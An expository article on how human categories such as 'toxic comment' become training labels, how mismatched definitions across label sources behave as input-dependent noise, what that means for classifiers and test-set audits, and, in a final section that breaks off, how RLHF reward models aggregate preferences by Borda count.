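# Conceptual mismatch between human categories and the labels AI is trained on

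## How a human category becomes a label

Supervised learning is a standard way of building software that sorts things into categories. People collect examples, record a category for each one, called its label, and train a model on the labeled examples. The model then assigns the same categories to items nobody has sorted.

Labels come from a source such as a hospital's records, a company's customer database or a group of paid raters. Each source uses a written or unwritten definition of the category, which may differ from the intended concept, the category that the people commissioning the model want it to recognise. Two sources can also use the same name for different categories. They have a definitional mismatch if they would label some items differently even when neither made a mistake, and those items are the contested cases.

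The category "toxic comment" is a good example because researchers have documented nearly every step in how it became a label. The best-known tool for scoring toxicity is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has run since 2017. It gives a piece of text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) put its peak traffic at 500 million requests a day and found 241 papers that use or study it. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.

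### From a loose idea to a trained model

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a scheme from political science that separates four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a word. The systematised concept is one specific formulation of it, usually an explicit definition. A measurement instrument applies that definition, and can be instructions for raters, a scoring rule or a classifier, for example. The measurements are the resulting values, which for a training set are the labels. Moving from each level to the next involves choices that can change the category.

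People draw the boundary of a category such as toxicity in different places, so labels have no single boundary to copy. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had been harassed were more likely than others to call a randomly chosen comment toxic.

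In Perspective API's *How it Works*, Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and will probably drive somebody out of the conversation. The second half of this definition is a claim about readers, and Hartmann and colleagues doubt it. They point to an experiment in which removing toxic content from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on them.

Wallach and colleagues would want a systematised concept to go further and name observable things. Their example is text that demeans social groups. They pick the groups, list linguistic patterns such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, count each pattern and add up the counts. Outsiders can object to the list without reading any code, and it gives them much more to object to than Jigsaw's single sentence does. One omission that came up in Wallach and colleagues' own work was the pattern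 of calling disabled people "inspirational".

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the form that raters fill in. Raters answer questions about swearing, insults, threats and attacks on identity, then rate the comment on a four-step scale, where "Toxic" means "rude, disrespectful, unreasonable, or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave". Hartmann and colleagues noticed that the public definition joins its two criteria with "and", while the form joins them with "or".

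The public definition covers comments that are both rude and likely to drive people away, while the form covers comments that are either or both. The contested cases are therefore comments with only one of these properties, such as "What a daft idea, tell us more" (an invented example), which is rude but unlikely to make anyone leave. One could read "otherwise" as implying that all rudeness drives people away. Even then, the public definition would cover only the rude comments, while the form would also cover comments that are off-putting without being rude.

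Labels depend on what raters can see as well as on the wording they are given. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studies Civil Comments, a public archive of comments from news sites. The archive's raters saw each comment without the one it answered. Other researchers later had raters relabel some of the replies with the earlier comment in view. A reply to a toxic comment was 2.48 times as likely to be labeled toxic as a reply to any other comment under the original labels, and 3.36 times as likely under the new ones. A model trained on the new labels but given only the reply lacks the earlier comment, which the raters saw. Such missing information is called hidden context.

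Labels also depend on who assigns them. Goyal and colleagues had three pools of American raters score the toxicity of 25,500 comments: African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and a control pool of people who identified as neither. On about 12% of the comments, the average rating from either identity pool differed from the control pool's by at least one full step of the scale. Some of these differences were toward higher toxicity and others toward lower, so the pools' ratings were almost the same overall. With only five ratings per comment from each pool, chance alone would produce some of these gaps.

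Replacing the raters with a language model causes a larger change. Yue and Vance gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 the same toxicity question and definitions that the raters had used. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, the model flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

Then someone has to turn several votes into one label, and researchers have done this in different ways with the same archive:

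- Yue and Vance count a comment as toxic when at least half of its raters do.
- *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) uses the majority view.
- *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* (2020) puts a comment in its positive class if half the raters chose any one of six labels, among them "sexual explicit".

Most comments in Yue and Vance's data have four raters. When the raters split two against two, the first rule labels the comment toxic, and the second labels it non-toxic if a majority means more than half. The third rule can put a friendly but explicit comment in the positive class.

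Supervised training starts from these labels. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes an early case, the Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built in 1957. It computed a weighted sum of the pixels in a 20-by-20 image and chose one of two classes depending on whether the sum was positive. Whenever its answer differed from the label, it adjusted the weights slightly. Modern models have vastly more weights, but they are still trained by small corrections that bring the output closer to the label. This procedure doesn't use a definition of the category, so if the labels follow R ∪ L, a model that fits them well will follow R ∪ L too, and it will score well when tested on further labels from the same source.

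The model can also add distortions. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) note in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* that models often learn the simplest associations that predict the labels. For example, a model can learn to associate toxicity with the names of groups that people often attack. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, though neither the public definition nor the raters' form would justify that score.

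### One name, several categories

Sources that share a category name can differ in at least five respects, and toxicity research supplies an example of each.

| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| Where the boundary lies | One definition of "toxic" requires rudeness and a likely departure; another accepts either. |
| How fine the categories are | In a set of Wikipedia comments "toxic" is one of six labels, beside "insult" and "threat"; *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* merges all six into one class. |
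| What counts as one unit | Raters judge a whole comment; Perspective scores only its first 501 characters. |
| What purpose the label serves | A news site wants to find comments that spoil a discussion; a political scientist wants to count uncivil tweets by members of Congress. |
| When the label was made | Perspective gave many of the same texts a different verdict after Jigsaw retrained its model. |

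Hartmann and colleagues report measurements for the last two rows. Against human coding of incivility in congressional tweets, Perspective's scores reached an F1 of at most 0.33 at any cut-off the researchers chose. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are right with the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect.) To measure change over time, they compared versions of Perspective on one benchmark. A later version moved about 10,000 texts from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, reducing the number of texts labelled toxic by 49%. There were reasons to retrain, since slurs and coded language change, and some of the movement may be the correction of old errors. But Jigsaw did not number the versions, and researchers who compared scores from different years could not tell whether the comments or the category had changed.

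### Slips and shifts

A definitional mismatch is easy to confuse with carelessness. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to keep them apart. They write the label that rater i gives to item j on occasion t as

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

where μ_j is the item's true label, β_j the error that comes from the item's difficulty, ρ_i the rater's stable habits and σ_ijt a momentary lapse. Their example of a lapse is a rater who marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true on one occasion and false on another.

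Adding raters reduces the effect of careless mistakes. If each of five raters mislabels one item in ten, independently of the others, their majority vote is wrong on fewer than one item in a hundred. A definitional mismatch lies in μ_j because the two sources have different true labels, so adding raters only makes each source's labels match its own definition more closely. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses a person's height in similar terms. Repeated readings from an unbiased ruler converge on the right number, but someone has to decide whether height includes shoes.

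A rater's stable habit, ρ_i, is hard to interpret. A rater who regularly calls sarcasm toxic may be biased, or may hold a different and defensible idea of toxicity. Chew and colleagues therefore also allow each rater to have their own truth, and propose a way to check whether a shared truth or individual truths better suit a given task. Machine-learning researchers often call all of this label noise, a term for any random or systematic difference between the recorded labels and the wanted ones.

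Sources also differ in the items they receive. If X is an item and Y is its label, the probability of a given pair is P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X). In covariate shift, P(X) changes, so the mix of items is different but each item keeps the same label. In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, so the same item gets a different label. Definitional mismatch is a form of concept shift.

The share of comments that receive a label depends on both the label's definition and which comments were collected. In the collections that Yue and Vance compare, 7.6% of the news comments are toxic, while 43.3% of the comments from the social network Gab are hate speech. Hate speech, which targets people for characteristics such as race or religion, is the narrower category, yet its share is far larger. Much of the difference must come from which comments were collected, since the people who built the Gab collection searched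 for conversations containing hate keywords. Measuring how much the definitions contribute would require applying both to the same comments.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to capture. Jacobs and Wallach use "construct" for an abstraction that people cannot observe directly and must infer from something observable, called a proxy. Income is a common proxy for socioeconomic status, but it gives the wrong status for an artist with a large fortune and a small income. COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool in the American justice system, uses a new arrest within two years as its proxy for a new crime. This proxy counts false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest. Some health-care programmes use the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. Validity differs from reliability, which is whether repeating a measurement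 gives the same result. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree that takes several kinds of evidence to support.

High accuracy is weak evidence that a model captures toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues point out that toxicity test sets usually derive from the annotation scheme behind Perspective's own training data. High accuracy on such a test shows that the model reproduces the scheme, but not that the scheme captures toxicity.

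A measure can be valid even when people disagree about how to define what it measures. In *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) observe that psychologists make progress on intelligence without a consensus definition. They ask only that researchers state their assumptions, which many do not do. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, cite a review of 445 tests for language models, more than half of which used a contested definition or none. Wallach and colleagues find that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. In two well-known tests for stereotypes, this left the paid raters to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

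### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can partly answer how much harm a mismatch does by working out how a trained classifier will behave when definitions differ in a stated way, but it cannot establish how often real definitions differ like that. Experiments come closest to isolating the effect of the definition, because the researcher can keep the items the same and change only the question put to human raters or the text given to a language model. Preference data, in which people choose the better of two answers from a model, allow a similar comparison when different groups choose by different criteria.

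Comparisons of existing datasets use categories that people actually use, but they mix concept shift with covariate shift unless someone relabels shared items. Other tests use ontologies, which are formal lists of categories and the relations between them. They measure how well people or programs can match the categories of one ontology to those of another. This skill is needed to notice a mismatch, but the tests seldom examine how the result affects a trained model.

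Case reports from company databases show that mismatches happen in ordinary work, and sometimes describe the consequences. They don't show how often mismatches happen, because firms rarely write up databases that caused no trouble. Medical systems in use allow a stronger check, because the label can be compared with a second measure, the patient's later health. Trials of remedies, such as a more detailed codebook (the document that gives labellers their definitions, boundary rules and examples), test whether a clearer specification changes the labels. The better trials also test whether the new labels are closer to the intended concept.

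## What theory predicts when sources define a category differently

Suppose a company trains one toxicity classifier on comments from two sources. Source A's raters follow the form's definition, which uses "or", and source B's follow Jigsaw's public definition, which uses "and". Assume for now that the raters make no mistakes. The contested cases get the label 1 (toxic) from A and 0 from B.

### What a classifier learns from pooled sources

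Let x be an item as the model sees it, w_s(x) the share of the training items like x that came from source s, and c_s(x) the label that source s gives to x, either 0 or 1. A label picked at random from the pool at x is 1 with probability

q(x) = Σ_s w_s(x) · c_s(x)

Most classifiers output a probability p. The training penalty is usually −log p when the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when it is 0. If q(x) is the share of items like x that are labeled 1, the average penalty at x is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). Its slope, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q, so a flexible model with enough data learns to estimate q(x). If the company then calls everything above 0.5 toxic, the model applies the definition of whichever source supplied more of the items like x.

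The company-wide share can mislead here because w_s(x) depends on x. Suppose A supplies 70% of all comments and B supplies 30%, but only 2% of A's comments are contested, compared with 10% of B's. A thousand pooled comments then include 14 contested ones from A and 30 from B. The estimate for a contested comment is 14/44, or about 0.32, so the model predicts B's label.

In a simpler case, both sources draw the same mix of comments. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of comments are agreed to be toxic, 10% are contested and 80% are agreed to be non-toxic, and that A supplies 70% of the data in each group. The model's estimates are then 1 for the agreed toxic comments, 0.7 for the contested ones and 0 for the rest, so it labels every contested comment toxic. On pooled test data, its output matches the given labels for 70% of the contested comments and all of the others, an overall accuracy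 of 97%.

If the company intended B's definition, the model is wrong on every contested case. Its accuracy is 90%, but its precision, the share of flagged items that belong in the category, is only 50%. If A's share drops to 45%, the estimate for contested cases falls to 0.45 and the model no longer flags any of them.

| Training data | Contested cases | Score on pooled test data | Accuracy by A's definition | Accuracy by B's definition |
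|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supplies 70% | all in | 97% | 100% | 90% |
| A supplies 45% | all out | 95.5% | 90% | 100% |
| A supplies 70%, and the input shows the source | in for A's items, out for B's | 100% | 97% | 93% |

For a company that wants B's definition, the second row is better than the first, at 100% instead of 90%, but the pooled score is lower. In general, the pooled score is 1 − d · min(w, 1 − w), where d is the share of contested cases and w is A's share of the data. With 10% contested cases, the pooled score can't fall below 95%, whichever definition the company wants.

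The probabilities carry more information than the verdicts. In the first row, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8 would replace A's definition with B's. But choosing that cut-off would require knowing that an estimate of 0.7 reflects two definitions and not, say, a comment that is hard to read.

### When the input shows its source

The third row of the table covers items that carry traces of their source. A's comments might be shorter than B's, or one hospital's equipment might leave a mark on its chest X-rays. If the traces are clear enough, w_A(x) is 1 for A's items and 0 for B's, and the model can score 100% on the pooled labels by applying A's definition to A's items and B's definition to B's.

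The company could not detect this problem from that score. When the model classifies a comment from a new site, the definition it applies depends on which source the comment resembles. Two comments with the same content could get different verdicts because one is longer. The company can test for this by changing only the trace, for example by padding a contested comment with neutral words, and checking whether the verdict changes.

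If the company records the source as a separate input, the model can still learn both definitions, but the user can choose B's definition by setting that input to "B" for every new item. This works only if the model relies on the recorded source and not on the traces.

### Assumptions behind the calculation

The flip at a 50% share requires a model that can tell contested cases from agreed ones. If it can't distinguish them from agreed members, perhaps because the difference lies in hidden context such as an earlier comment, it gives both groups the same estimate. With A at 45%, that estimate is (10 + 4.5)/20, or 0.725, so the contested cases stay in the category even though B supplies most of the data. If the model instead confuses contested cases with agreed non-members, the estimate with A at 70% is 7/90, or about 0.08, so the contested cases stay out even though A supplies most of the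 data. Real models probably fall somewhere in between, and where they fall depends a good deal on hidden context.

Slips matter less. If every rater mislabels one item in ten at random, the estimate for contested cases moves from 0.7 to 0.66, which is still above 0.5. Random mislabeling at any rate e below one half moves the estimate from w to 0.5 + (w − 0.5)(1 − 2e), which is always on the same side of 0.5 as w.

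The calculation also assumes that each source applies one fixed rule. If a source's raters hold different ideas of toxicity, that source is itself a pool, and the formula applies to raters instead of sources.

### Symmetric and class-dependent noise

Computer scientists have shown that some kinds of label noise do little harm. Whether those results apply when sources define a category differently depends on which labels are wrong.

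In symmetric noise, every label flips with the same probability η, whatever the item. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why learning survives this. If a classifier is truly wrong on a share R of items, it disagrees with a share

R(1 − η) + (1 − R)η = η + (1 − 2η)R

of the noisy labels. When η is below one half, this number rises with R, so the classifier that looks best on noisy labels is also the best one in truth. With 20% of labels flipped, a perfect classifier disagrees with 20% of them and a classifier with 10% true error disagrees with 26%. The gap has shrunk from ten points to six, so it takes more data to see, but the order is intact.

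Class-dependent noise has a different flip rate for each true class. Imagine raters who miss 30% of toxic comments and wrongly flag 10% of the others. A transition matrix, usually written T, records these rates:

| True class | Recorded as non-toxic | Recorded as toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Toxic | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If 70% of toxic comments and 10% of non-toxic comments are labelled "toxic", a comment whose true probability of being toxic is p has probability q = 0.7p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.6p of being labelled "toxic". Anyone who knows these two rates can calculate p = (q − 0.1)/0.6. A comment with q = 0.46 falls below the usual cut-off of 0.5, but its true probability of being toxic is 0.6. The right cut-off for q is 0.4, which corresponds to p = 0.5.

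Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues proved in *Learning with Noisy Labels* that a shifted cut-off of this kind recovers the best classifier for the clean labels, provided the two flip rates sum to less than 1. They also showed how to correct the training penalty itself. With the rates above, a comment recorded as toxic gets 1.5 times the penalty for a toxic comment minus 0.5 times the penalty for a non-toxic one. Averaged over the flips, the corrected penalty equals the one the true label would give. On one synthetic dataset, their methods reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

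In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) extended the method to neural networks with many classes. Their "backward" correction multiplies the penalties by the inverse of T, as in the example just given. Their "forward" correction has the network predict the clean label, uses T to convert that into a prediction of the noisy label, and compares this with the recorded label. The forward correction did better in their experiments.

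Both versions need the matrix T, which does not come with the data. Patrini and colleagues estimate it from "perfect examples", items that certainly belong to one class. Among comments that are certainly toxic, the share recorded as toxic gives the 0.7 in the matrix. They found that this estimate was the weak point of the procedure.

### Why a mismatch is input-dependent noise

If B's definition is the intended one in the earlier pool with A at 70%, every wrong label falls on a contested case. Among the items that B excludes, the contested ones are mislabeled 70% of the time and the agreed non-members never are. The error rate therefore depends on the item, even within one class, which researchers call input-dependent or instance-dependent noise. The usual examples, as in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026), are ambiguous or degraded inputs that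 raters find hard. But both groups of raters may label a contested comment instantly and with full confidence.

The class-dependent correction still misclassifies the contested cases. The flip rate is 7/90, or about 7.8%, averaged over everything B excludes, and zero for members. Those rates put the corrected cut-off at about 0.54, but the estimate for contested cases is 0.7, which is still above it. Estimating T from the clearest examples would do no better, because those are the items the sources agree on, so they would suggest there is no noise.

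*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) describes class-dependent noise as still the standard assumption, and cites good practical results even where the noise may vary between items. Such results are possible because much input-dependent noise is mild enough that correct labels stay in the majority for every input. Noise is called Massart noise when the flip rate at every input stays below some bound less than one half. If B's definition is the intended one, the pool with A at 45% meets this condition and the model learns B's definition without any correction, but the pool with A at 70% violates it.

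The concentration of wrong labels therefore matters more than their number. In an example from Diochnos, classifiers sort strings of zeros and ones, and each classifier must give the same label to all strings with the same number of ones. An adversary picks some of these groups, which together make up a share ε of the data, and flips slightly more than half of the training labels in each. Every classifier that best fits the altered data is then wrong on all of those groups. Flipping little more than ε/2 of the labels thus produces an error of at least ε. By the same arithmetic, an unwanted definition that supplies just over 5% of all labels can cause a 10% error if those labels fall on the contested cases. Symmetric noise at 5% would leave the best classifier unchanged.

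### Why more data does not remove it

Collecting more comments in the same proportions brings the model's estimate closer to q(x). That was the problem to begin with.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, turn this into a general limit. They treat the noisy and the clean labels as two domains that differ only by concept shift. At every input they compare how strongly the noisy labels favour the right class with how strongly the clean labels do. For two classes the ratio is

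(q(x) − ½) / (p(x) − ½)

or zero if this is negative, where p(x) is the clean probability. With B intended and A at 70%, the ratio is 1 on agreed items. On contested cases it would be 0.2/(−0.5), so it counts as zero.

Let ε be the share of items with little or no such signal. Zhu and colleagues prove that no learning method can guarantee an excess error below ε(K − 1)/K plus a term that shrinks as the data grow, where K is the number of classes. In the worked example ε is 10% and K is 2, so the floor is 5%, the same as tossing a coin on each contested case. This is a worst-case result. A method that happened to favour B's definition would do better, but the labels give no reason to favour it.

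Ignoring the label noise during training provably comes close to the best possible guarantee. A linear classifier trained this way set the best result at the time on CIFAR-N, a set of images with real human labeling mistakes. Its features came from a network trained without labels. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) also finds a minimum error proportional to the noise level, and cites this as a reason to collect some clean labels.

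An experiment on hate speech fits the prediction. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compares training on majority labels, on the full spread of votes, and with a separate output for each rater, using posts at the boundary between hateful and merely offensive. None of these methods recovered accuracy on the boundary posts, though one model became suitably uncertain about them. The raters had also highlighted the words behind their judgments. In 73% of the pairs of raters who chose different labels, their highlights overlapped substantially. This suggests that they saw the same evidence but set different thresholds, since carelessness would more likely have produced scattered highlights.

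### What would identify the intended labels

The same pool of labels can arise in several ways. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, consider an item whose recorded label is positive with probability 0.7. The item could be certainly positive, with raters erring 30% of the time, or it could be positive with probability 0.7, with raters missing 10% of positives and wrongly flagging 23.3% of negatives. The same 0.7 would result if 70% of labels came from a source whose wider definition includes the item and the rest from a source whose definition excludes it. Collecting more labels determines only the combined result of the flip rates and the clean probabilities, as *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) also points out.

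For ordinary noise, Liu and colleagues prove that three labels per item are necessary and sufficient to recover the flip rates at that item, if the labels are independent given the true class and each carries some information about it. The patterns of agreement among the three labels then distinguish an unreliable rater from an uncertain item.

Contested cases fail the second condition. A rater drawn from the pool calls such a comment toxic with probability 0.7, whether the company intends A's definition or B's. The flip rate is therefore 0.7 if the comment lies outside the intended concept and 0.3 if it lies inside. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires these two rates to sum to less than 1 at every input for learning to be possible. Here they sum to 1, so the label reveals nothing about the true class. Adding a hundred raters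 from the same pool would measure the 70:30 split more precisely but would not show which definition the company intended.

The result of Liu and colleagues also holds only up to swapping the names of the classes, so something outside the result has to settle which class is which. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) does this by assuming that one named annotator is more likely to say "yes" when the truth is "yes". When there are two definitions, someone similarly has to decide whose definition counts.

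The company therefore needs to find out where the sources differ and decide which source's definition it meant. To find the differences, it needs both sources to label some of the same items, with a record of who gave each label. A theorem in *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) gives a way to work out how many. If two sources label the same n randomly chosen items, the measured rate of disagreement lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 items and 95% confidence, this margin is 4.3 percentage points, so if the measured rate is 10%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 14%. Getting within one point takes more than 18,000 items.

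For the second task, a modest number of labels made under the intended definition can reveal a problem. If 10% of items are contested, a random sample of 50 will contain none of them only about once in 200 tries. Teaching a model the right boundary takes more labels, especially if the contested cases are of many kinds. If the source of every label is recorded and the company knows it meant B, the easiest fix is to drop A's labels on contested cases.

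### A limit on satisfying two definitions at once

Perhaps the company would like a classifier that both sources find acceptable. Let e_A and e_B be the classifier's error rates against the two definitions on the same items, and let d be the share of contested cases. Then

e_A + e_B ≥ d

The two definitions label a contested item differently, so the classifier's single answer must be wrong under at least one of them. Each contested item therefore adds at least one error to the combined count, and the other items can't lower it. Dividing by the total number of items gives the inequality.

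At least one of the two error rates must then be d/2 or higher. In the worked example, a classifier can be perfect by one definition and 10% wrong by the other, or 5% wrong by both, but the two error rates can't add up to less than 10%. The argument doesn't depend on training, so it applies equally to hand-written rules, language models and human moderators. It also applies to a model that chooses the better of two answers for people who judge by different criteria, where d is the share of pairs on which they disagree.

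The inequality explains a term in a well-known result. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, study classifiers that learn in one domain and work in another. Written for sources A and B, their bound, leaving out the terms for limited data, is

e_B(h) ≤ e_A(h) + ½D + λ

Here h is the classifier, and each source's error is measured on its own items. D measures the difference between the two sets of inputs that this kind of classifier can detect. The joint error, λ, is the lowest e_A + e_B that a single classifier of that kind can achieve. If the sources share their inputs, D is zero and λ is at least d, so λ reflects the definitional mismatch.

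Engineers often deal with a new domain by transforming the data so that the old and new inputs look alike. This reduces D but doesn't reconcile the definitions, and it can even increase λ. When inputs show which source they came from, one classifier can apply each source's definition to that source's items, so λ can be zero even if D is large. Removing the traces of the source forces the classifier to give a single answer on contested cases, and the inequality applies again. Estimating λ also requires labels from B as well as A, and people who already had plenty of B's labels would seldom need A's.

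### Audits of test labels

This makes the labels in test sets important, since they decide what counts as an error. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) drew wide attention to how many of these labels were wrong with an audit of ten popular test sets, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used a model to flag items with doubtful-looking labels and showed each one to five paid workers. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it. By this standard, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. The rate was 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 5.8% for the image collection ImageNet and about 10% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches.

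Many of the "errors" they found look more like contested cases than slips. Of the 2,916 bad labels in ImageNet, workers agreed on a replacement for 1,428. For another 597, they thought both the old label and the model's suggestion applied. Among IMDB film reviews, which are labeled either positive or negative, workers chose the opposite label for 173 of the 725 supposed errors and reached no majority on the other 552.

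The method is also better at finding inconsistent labels than at finding a wrong definition. It assumes class-dependent noise and flags labels that conflict with what a model has learned from similar items. If everyone who labeled a dataset used the same unintended definition, the model would learn that definition too, and the labels would not conflict with it.

Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, a smaller image set. But on the items with corrected labels, larger models matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller models, and the right labels less often. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that the small network ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet if the share of mislabeled items rose by 6%. Those networks are old, but the pooled-source calculation predicts this pattern for systematic errors, which a more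 capable model can fit more closely.

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabeled four datasets used to train and test models that draw a box around each object and name it. They found 60% more objects than were originally labeled in KITTI, a set of street scenes, and 40% more in COCO, a set of everyday photographs. Only 0.1% to 2.6% of the original objects had the wrong name. Models' scores changed, but their rankings again stayed largely the same. Error-finding methods that had done well on artificial label noise did poorly on these real errors.

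Penquitt and colleagues call missing boxes the main source of label errors, but they found more of them partly because they changed the definition of what to label. They told annotators to mark even uncertain and partly visible objects, and they counted objects in regions that KITTI's makers had deliberately set aside as "don't care". They acknowledge such differences in convention. When they kept only objects at least 40 pixels high whose class was at least 80% certain, the number of missing boxes in KITTI fell from 22,710 to 961. Most of the missing boxes are therefore for small or doubtful objects, where the question is which objects should be labeled.

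### Label convergence

If human labels contradict each other, there should be a score that no model can beat. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024), in *Label Convergence*, tried to estimate it for object detection. They used 5,000 photographs from LVIS, a dataset with 1,203 categories. Two people had labeled each photograph independently under the same guidelines. The researchers treated one person's boxes as a model's predictions and the other's as the truth, swapping the roles at random. They then computed mean average precision, the usual score for detectors. The 95% confidence interval was 62.6 to 67.5 out of 100. The best detector they tested scored 66.8, and they concluded that label quality, not model capacity, was now the main constraint on LVIS.

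That conclusion treats human agreement as an upper limit on model accuracy, but the worked example shows that a model can exceed it. When A supplies 70% of labels, two labels drawn independently for the same contested case agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. Overall agreement is therefore 95.8%, but the model scores 97% because it always gives the majority label in contested cases, while human labelers give it only 70% of the time. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst also note that a model could exceed their estimate by following a dominant labeling convention. Human agreement equals the model's score only when the two definitions have equal shares of the labels, and a model that is given each item's source can reach 100%.

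The estimate deliberately leaves out definitional mismatch between datasets. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst also had two pairs of labelings, one for COCO and one for Open Images, in which the second team followed different guidelines from the first. Agreement was much lower, at about 28 and 21 points. They declined to treat these figures as ceilings because the figures reflected differences between guidelines rather than disagreement among people following the same ones. The files also had other faults, including a skewed choice of images, so the low agreement can't be attributed to the guidelines alone.

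Later work has questioned how to measure agreement. Detection scores count two boxes as matching only if they overlap by more than a set amount, and *Quantifying Annotation Agreement in Object Detection with Optimal Transport* (2026) objects that such cut-offs discard information about how badly two annotators differ. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) deals with accuracy ceilings for recognising emotions and the bias that comes from having few labels per item. For example, if opinion on an item splits 70:30, two randomly chosen raters will agree 58% of the time, and their labels will then show no disagreement.

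## Preference data collected under different criteria

Chatbot developers also train on another kind of label, a person's choice between two answers. A language model answers the same request twice, and a rater picks the better answer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict such choices, then adjusts the chatbot so that the reward model scores its answers higher. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

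"Better" can mean more helpful, safer or more polite, and the recorded choice usually doesn't show which one the rater had in mind.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a a score r(a) and assumes that raters choose a over b with probability

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scored option's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 80% of raters choose b over a, the best-fitting score for b is higher than a's by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

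*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains how the next step can magnify such a lead. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for drifting far from its original behaviour. With ideal training, the new probability of an answer is then proportional to its old probability times e^(k·r), where r is the answer's score and k sets how much the scores count. A lead of 1.39 multiplies the odds of b over a by four if k = 1, and by about a thousand if k = 5.

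The Bradley-Terry model treats raters as interchangeable, so when they split evenly between two answers, it scores the answers as about equally good. But an even split could also come from two groups with strong and opposite preferences, or from two groups answering different questions.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns in such cases. They count the rater's identity, the criterion the rater applied, passing mistakes and anything only the rater could see as hidden context, which is missing from the reward model's input. They write the value of answer a in context z as u(a, z). A rater in context z picks the answer with the higher u(a, z), but the reward model has to give each answer a single score across all contexts.

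A theorem shows that a reward model's scores rank answers by Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of comparing any pair of answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

The proof rests on a property of the best fit. Leaving aside a small penalty on extreme scores, the slope of the training penalty is zero there, which means that for every answer a

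Σ_b P_model(a over b) = Σ_b P_observed(a over b)

The model therefore predicts exactly as many wins for each answer as that answer received. Since predicted wins rise with the score, an answer with more wins has a higher score. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) contains a separate proof of the same ranking, and Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

An invented example shows what this does to mixed criteria. Someone makes a harmful request, and the possible answers are detailed help, a polite refusal and gibberish. Raters judging helpfulness rank them in that order. Raters judging harmlessness put the refusal first, gibberish second and detailed help last. If 60% of the comparisons are about helpfulness, the win rates are:

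| Answer | Against detailed help | Against refusal | Against gibberish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed help | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Refusal | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Gibberish | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

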